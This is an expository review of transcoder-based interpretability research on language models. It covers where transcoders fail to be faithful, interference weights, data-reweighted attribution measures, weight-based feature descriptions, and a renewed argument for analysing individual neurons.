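Dunefsky and colleagues found a clear discrepancy when studying tc8[235]. All the feature's top examples used "caught" as a participle, as in "He was caught", so they compared that sentence with "He caught the ball". They measured the feature's activation in the ordinary model, and again after replacing every earlier MLP layer with its transcoder.

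| Feature | Text | Original earlier MLPs | Earlier MLPs replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| tc8[235] | "He was caught" | 19.97 | 16.45 |
| tc8[235] | "He caught the ball" | 0.81 | 9.00 |
| tc8[355] | "(Leisman, 1976;" | 12.48 | 4.86 |
| tc8[355] | "(Leisman 1976;" | 12.13 | 4.91 |

The participle activates tc8[235] about 25 times as strongly as the ordinary past tense in the original model, but less than twice as strongly with transcoders. The earlier MLP layers evidently help separate the two uses, and the transcoders capture only part of this effect. Dunefsky and colleagues found paths through the word "was", but with only mild attributions. With transcoders, tc8[355] remained insensitive to the comma but lost about 60% of its activation.

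Errors also add up across the model. Replacing all 12 MLP layers of GPT2-small with transcoders raised its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token, from 3.59 to 4.23 nats. This rise of 0.64 nats means that the geometric mean probability of the correct token fell to a little over half of what it was. The loss was 4.06 nats when the original MLP layers 0 and 11 were left in place.

Replacing every earlier layer is a harsher test than the circuit analysis, which takes its activations from the unmodified model. Errors in early layers accumulate because they change the input to later ones. But as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out, a replacement that exactly reproduced each layer's computation would give similar results whether it received the original inputs or inputs altered by earlier replacements. The drop in tc8[355] therefore indicates real errors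 in the transcoders, even if it exaggerates the error in any one link.

### The right output by the wrong mechanism

Even a transcoder with accurate outputs might compute them differently from the model. Olah (2025) makes this argument in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note from Anthropic that he describes as very preliminary. His example is a layer that computes the absolute value of each number in its input:

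y_i = ReLU(x_i) + ReLU(−x_i)

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs finds almost exactly this solution. Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical copies of p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, ...). The transcoder developed a new feature, which contributes

p × ReLU(λ p · x − b)

where λ and b are constants. This feature fires on p and writes p. The original layer treats p like any other input, but the transcoder gains from memorising it, because it can then handle p with one active feature when the true solution needs three. Both the repetition and the pressure towards sparsity are necessary for this to happen.

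The difference appears in the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each output changes with each input. In the original layer, each output depends only on its own input, so every off-diagonal entry is zero. With the memorised feature, a small increase in the first input at p also raises the second and third outputs. An analyst reading the transcoder's weights would find a connection between three numbers that the layer processes separately.

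Olah's proposed remedy, Jacobian matching, adds a penalty for this difference to the training objective:

‖J_MLP − J_TC‖²

Comparing the full matrices would take an enormous amount of computation, so the method multiplies both by random vectors and compares the results. In the toy example, this removed the memorised feature, although some other features stayed slightly off their true directions. Olah also warns that barely active features with large weights could let a transcoder get around the method. He doesn't expect a perfect match to be desirable in a real model, because each neuron helps represent several features and so adds irrelevant terms to the Jacobian.

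Measurements suggest that the problem also occurs in real language models, not just in the toy case. In *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, Lindsey, Chen and colleagues compared transcoders with an alternative that switches whole linear maps on and off. For the same number of active units, the alternative's Jacobians were much closer to those of the original layers, and transcoders seemed to get worse as they grew. This is partly because the rank of a transcoder's Jacobian can't exceed its number of active features. Lindsey and colleagues also describe transcoder features that work like entries in a lookup table for addition, such as one for 6 + 9 ending in 5. Other research suggests that models add by transforming a geometric representation of numbers, in which case the table gives correct answers but doesn't show how the model computes them.

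*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* reports a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between the two Jacobians for layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. Nearly all of that similarity comes from features that closely match a single neuron, and the remaining features alone reach only about 0.05. Most of those remaining features, and therefore their weight terms, also seem to depend on the random seed used in training. When the researchers trained two transcoders with a million features each, changing only the seed, about 22,000 features in one had a close match in the other, and nearly half of these closely matched a single neuron.

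These figures need some caution. A Jacobian describes only very small changes to the input, and by Olah's argument even a good transcoder should score below 1. The measurements also come from newer and larger models than GPT2-small. In favor of transcoders, Korznikov and colleagues found that transcoders recover a good part of the true structure in their small model with known neurons. Transcoders still did better than SAEs when their sparsity no longer matched the model's. With 4 active features instead of 8, their average similarity to the true output vectors was 0.661, against 0.378 for SAEs.

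Cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic uses for its circuit graphs, can also misrepresent the steps a model computes. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found this in a small model that computes a logical formula in two steps. There, a cross-layer transcoder can replace the two steps with several one-step shortcuts and still match the model's behaviour. Each transcoder in the 2024 method writes only to its own layer's output, so it can't learn these particular shortcuts.

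## Reading the weight term alone: from the first check in 2024 to the interference studies of 2026

The weight term between two features doesn't show how often the earlier one fires, or whether the two ever fire on the same text. An analyst who reads a pullback without data assumes that the features with the largest weight terms are the ones that drive the later feature in practice.

### The first check

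Dunefsky and colleagues tested this assumption when they first described the method in April 2024. They ranked the features of an earlier transcoder once by weight term to a later feature and once by average attribution over a dataset, then counted how many features were in the top k of both lists.

| Earlier transcoder | Later feature | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| layer 0 | tc5[12450] | 60% | 50% | 44% |
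| layer 2 | tc8[89] | 30% | 25% | 14% |

The layer 0 transcoder has more than 23,000 features, so two unrelated rankings would share well under 1% of their top 50. Weight terms therefore carry information about which features matter. Dunefsky and colleagues called them a decent estimator, which seems generous for the second pair, where seven of the ten largest weight terms belonged to features outside the top ten contributors. They tested only these two pairs, both from their other work, so the results can't show what is typical.

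A low overlap also has two possible explanations. One is that the weight term picks out a real cause that has little effect on the average because it is seldom active. For example, a feature for Polish surnames may have a large weight term to a general surname feature but contribute little on average, since Polish surnames are rare in the dataset. The other is that the large weight term belongs to a link that the model never uses.

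### Why unused links exist

Unused links arise because a model represents many more features than its residual stream has dimensions, so the features' directions can't all be perpendicular. A stream of two numbers can hold only two perpendicular directions. If it holds three features of length 1, spaced 120 degrees apart, a later feature that reads the first one also has a weight term of −0.5 with each of the others, even if it is unrelated to them.

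In GPT2-small, the residual stream has 768 dimensions. If the features' directions were random, a typical cosine similarity between two of them would be about 0.04, but the largest of 23,000 such similarities would be about 0.15 by chance. A list sorted by weight term puts these chance similarities near the top.

Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call these accidental links interference weights. They consider several definitions. One is the difference between the model's actual weight and the ideal weight it would have if its features weren't crowded together. Under another, which later work adopted, a weight is interference if, judged by its effect on the loss, it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Such a weight is still part of the model and would have its effect if the earlier feature fired, but it is misleading as an explanation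 of what the model does on ordinary text.

### Reweighting by data

Ameisen and colleagues found this problem in an 18-layer model with cross-layer transcoders. Many of the largest weight terms for a feature that promotes the names of games connected it to features with no clear relation to games. The exceptions included another game-name feature and one for ultimate frisbee.

Ameisen and colleagues then sampled 1,000 features and checked which of their links joined features that fired together at least once in about 150 million tokens. Among links with the smallest weight terms, often fewer than one in ten did. Even among links with positive weight terms beyond the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion joined features that never fired together. They treat this as suggestive rather than conclusive evidence of interference, because a larger dataset might contain the rare tokens on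 which those links matter. Negative links are harder to judge, because a strong one may be what prevents the two features from firing together.

One remedy is to multiply each weight term by a statistic of how the two features behave on real text. Let V be the weight term, a_i the earlier feature's activation and a_j the later one's, and let E denote an average over all tokens in a dataset. The expected residual attribution, or ERA, is

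ERA = V × E[a_i × 1(a_j > 0)]

where 1(a_j > 0) equals 1 when the later feature is active and 0 otherwise. This is the average direct contribution to the later feature, counting only tokens where that feature fires. Because weak activations are often hard to interpret, Ameisen and colleagues also define a target-weighted version, TWERA, in which tokens count in proportion to the later feature's activation:

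TWERA = V × E[a_i a_j] / E[a_j]

Suppose the later feature fires on two tokens out of 100, with activations of 1 and 9, and the weight term is 2. If the earlier feature fires only on the first of these tokens, with an activation of 5, ERA is 0.1 and TWERA is 1. If it fires only on the second, ERA is still 0.1 but TWERA is 9.

When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the game feature's links by TWERA, many more of the top ones made sense. But TWERA scores are not input-invariant. On a dataset without Polish surnames, a link from the Polish surname feature would score zero no matter how large its weight term. TWERA also gave high scores to many links with extremely small weight terms, so it did more than remove accidental links. Neither measure handles inhibition well, because if one feature always prevents another from firing, the two never fire together and their link scores zero. Both also leave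 out routes through attention heads.

Restricting the analysis to a narrow domain worked better. Ameisen and colleagues examined the raw weight terms between features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition prompts. Most of these links were interpretable. For example, features for "6 + 9" and "7 + 8" fed features that promote numbers ending in 5. Outside such domains, they found the links mostly difficult to understand.

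A graph for a single prompt avoids much of the problem because it includes only features active on that prompt. According to Olah and colleagues, avoiding interference weights was the team's main reason for studying such graphs. However, each graph describes only one prompt, the limitation that input-invariant analysis was meant to remove.

### Feature descriptions from outliers

Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Insights*, tried to keep the weight terms and do without the dataset. Their method, WeightLens, automates much of what Dunefsky and colleagues had done by hand in the blind case studies. It assumes that a weight term is meaningful only if it is far larger than the others, and works through the layers from first to last:

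1. Compute the feature's de-embedding and keep the tokens whose scores are outliers, at least 4 standard deviations from the mean in GPT-2 and 4.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.
2. Compute the pullback to each earlier transcoder, keep the features whose weight terms lie at least 3 standard deviations out, and add the tokens that already describe those features.
3. Run the model on each candidate token and discard those that don't activate the feature.

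A final step merges different forms of the same word. WeightLens can also add the tokens the feature promotes in the model's output, though it has no way to validate them.

If weight terms followed a normal distribution, about 22 of the 16,384 features in a Gemma transcoder would pass the threshold in step 2 by chance. Running the model in step 3 removes many false candidates, but it uses a small amount of input-dependent information.

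WeightLens produced validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Coverage was highest in the early layers and, in Gemma and Llama, fell sharply in the middle layers, where many features depend on context. A feature counts towards these percentages if the method found at least some tokens that activate it, so its description may be incomplete.

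Golimblevskaia and colleagues used a scoring system based on a language model to compare WeightLens with methods that describe a feature from the texts that activate it most. WeightLens generally scored higher on clarity, which measures whether the language model can use the description to write texts that activate the feature. It scored lower on purity, which measures whether the feature fires mainly on texts that fit the description. So the tokens WeightLens lists do tend to activate the feature, but many features also fire on text the description doesn't cover.

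The validation step makes this hard to avoid because it favours features that respond to a token regardless of context. For a feature like tc8[355], which fires most strongly on semicolons in citations, the method could at best return the semicolon and would miss the citation. This isn't entirely due to weight-based analysis, since activation-based descriptions also tended to be poor for features where WeightLens found no description.

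### Every weight in a small model

Unlike the studies above, *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) established that a particular large weight was interference and not a useful link that the analysts had failed to understand. It used a transformer small enough to write out all of its links, with one layer, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and 2.9 million parameters. The transformer has no LayerNorm, so its weight terms are exact and need no scale factor.

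The researchers trained a transcoder with 4,096 features for the MLP layer, then computed the fixed weights between tokens, positions, features and output scores, including those through attention heads and those that set the attention scores. This gave about 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters. There are so many because the residual stream is narrow. For example, two matrices that connect 4,096 tokens to 4,096 outputs through 256 dimensions contain about 2 million numbers, but their product contains nearly 17 million.

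The main example comes from the word ACETYLCHOLINE, where the model should predict "E" after "IN". On the direct path from "IN" to the output, the largest weight promotes "utions", a continuation that never occurs in the training set. Whenever this weight affects the prediction, the prediction gets worse. The weight involves no transcoder feature, so a badly trained transcoder can't have caused it.

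Turner and colleagues score weights in two ways. Effectiveness measures how much a weight changes the model's output probabilities. It estimates the KL divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are, between the output with the weight and without it:

effectiveness = ½ E[Var_p(a)]

Here a lists the weight's effects on all the output scores, and the variance uses the model's own probabilities p. For a weight w that acts directly on the score of one token j, this becomes

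½ w² E[s² p_j (1 − p_j)]

where s is the source's activation. A large weight can therefore have very little effect if it promotes a token that is never plausible in context. With s = 1, a weight of 3 towards a token with probability 0.0001 scores about 0.00045. A weight of 1 towards a token with probability 0.3 scores 0.105, more than 200 times as much.

Helpfulness is how much removing the weight raises the model's loss on average. A positive value means the weight improves predictions, and a negative value means it harms them. This is the more direct test, but it takes little compute only for weights that act directly on the output scores. Estimating the average accurately also takes a lot of data, because a single weight usually helps on some tokens and hurts on others.

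The link from "IN" to "utions" is harmful and about a thousand times less effective than the strongest links from "IN". Sorting by effectiveness removes it from the top of the list and moves "E" up to second place, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often. But the largest weights are sometimes helpful. For a feature that fires on Chinese text, they promote the Chinese full stop and the first bytes of Chinese characters.

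A third case shows how a de-embedding can mislead. One feature fires on line breaks in blocks of program code, yet its direct weight from the line-break token is only weakly positive. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, but position effects that arrive through attention roughly cancel these. The signal that makes the feature fire comes through the attention heads. The direct weights mainly stop it from firing on other kinds of whitespace, so the most useful ones include strong negative weights, which an analyst who read only the top of the de-embedding would miss.

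Across the whole model, the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful. In the sample that Turner and colleagues tested, the most effective helpful weight within each type of link was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. At moderate levels of effectiveness, no threshold separated helpful weights from harmful ones.

### Too many useful weights

If most virtual weights were interference, removing them might leave a model small enough to read. Turner and colleagues removed weights, starting with the least effective. The unpruned model had a loss of 3.38 nats.

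| Share of weights removed | Weights left | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | about 182 million | 0.0001 |
| 70% | about 99 million | 0.011 |
| 85% | about 50 million | 0.070 |

These effects are small, and removing weights by size did far worse. But tens of millions of weights are still far too many to read for a one-layer model. Keeping only 1%, about as many weights as the original model has parameters, significantly damaged performance.

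A better measure of importance probably wouldn't solve this. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness. Turner and colleagues estimate that even preserving only 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.43% of the weights. That is still about 8 million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters. The estimate adds up effects measured one weight at a time, and removing many weights together may have a different result.

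Turner and colleagues conclude that the units are the problem. The same computation can need many links between one set of units and few between another. For instance, if the model treats all French word endings alike, a single link from a "French ending" unit could replace thousands of links from individual tokens. They haven't found such a set of units, and they acknowledge that some of their transcoder features respond to several unrelated things. Their result makes a readable global description look unlikely with ordinary transcoder features, but doesn't rule out one built from other units.

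Another response is to make the links sparse from the start. Turner and colleagues describe sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders, which mask the virtual weights between features during training so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. This leaves an analyst far fewer links to read, but training may remove links that the original model uses. Turner and colleagues cite related work by Drori on whole transformers trained with mostly zero weights, which found that the resulting circuits were small and interpretable but could be unfaithful to the model's computation.

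In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the Anthropic team behind much of this research has moved away over the past year from its long-term aim of fully decomposing models into interpretable components, and towards work that could help with AI safety within about 18 months.

### The renewed case for neurons

Transcoders exist because most researchers believed that single neurons were too hard to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged that belief in the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. The essay revisits InceptionV1, an image model that supplied some of the best-known examples of neurons that respond to several unrelated things. One of these neurons responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Cammarata, it detects a V shape that both share.

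Cammarata attributes most of the apparent confusion in InceptionV1 to its architecture and to weak research tools. With later architectural improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. The essay extends the argument to language models and presents it as a working hypothesis. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, according to an MIT Technology Review article cited in *Media Monitor* (2026).

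Anthropic published evidence in the same direction in November. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at both what makes neurons fire and what they add to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires on two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool and one about the author of a Gospel. In both cases it promotes "John", as in John the Ripper and the Gospel of John. Across the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

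A separate difficulty is the number of neurons needed. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, argues that neurons are sparse as well as easy to describe. In one large Qwen model, keeping the strongest 7.8% of the neurons in the parts of each layer that were in use raised the loss by only 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the largest model still needed about twenty times as many neurons per token as the smallest. By comparison, Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for the 18-layer model averaged 88 active features per token. An explanation in terms of neurons may therefore have many more parts than one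 in terms of features, even if each neuron is readable.

If the case for neurons holds up, attributions could still be factored into weights and activations without a transcoder. Shone and Dunlap (2026) note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that a neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the residual stream, just as a transcoder feature does. A simple ReLU neuron also reads from a single fixed direction. The weight term between two such neurons is the dot product of the first neuron's output vector and the second's input vector. Both vectors come from the model itself, so the term has no transcoder error.

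Many recent models, however, use gated neurons, which take two readings of the residual stream and multiply them. An earlier neuron then has two weight terms to a later one, and the effect of each depends on the later neuron's other reading, which changes with the input. Transcoders would still be useful in these models because each feature reads only one direction, which avoids this problem.

Interference would remain in either case. GPT-Neo-1.3B has 196,608 neurons across its 24 layers that share a residual stream of 2,048 numbers, so their input and output vectors can't all be perpendicular. The harmful link from "IN" to "utions" connects two vocabulary tokens, whose meanings nobody disputes. Using neurons would remove the transcoder's errors, but analysts would still have to work out which of the large weights the model uses.
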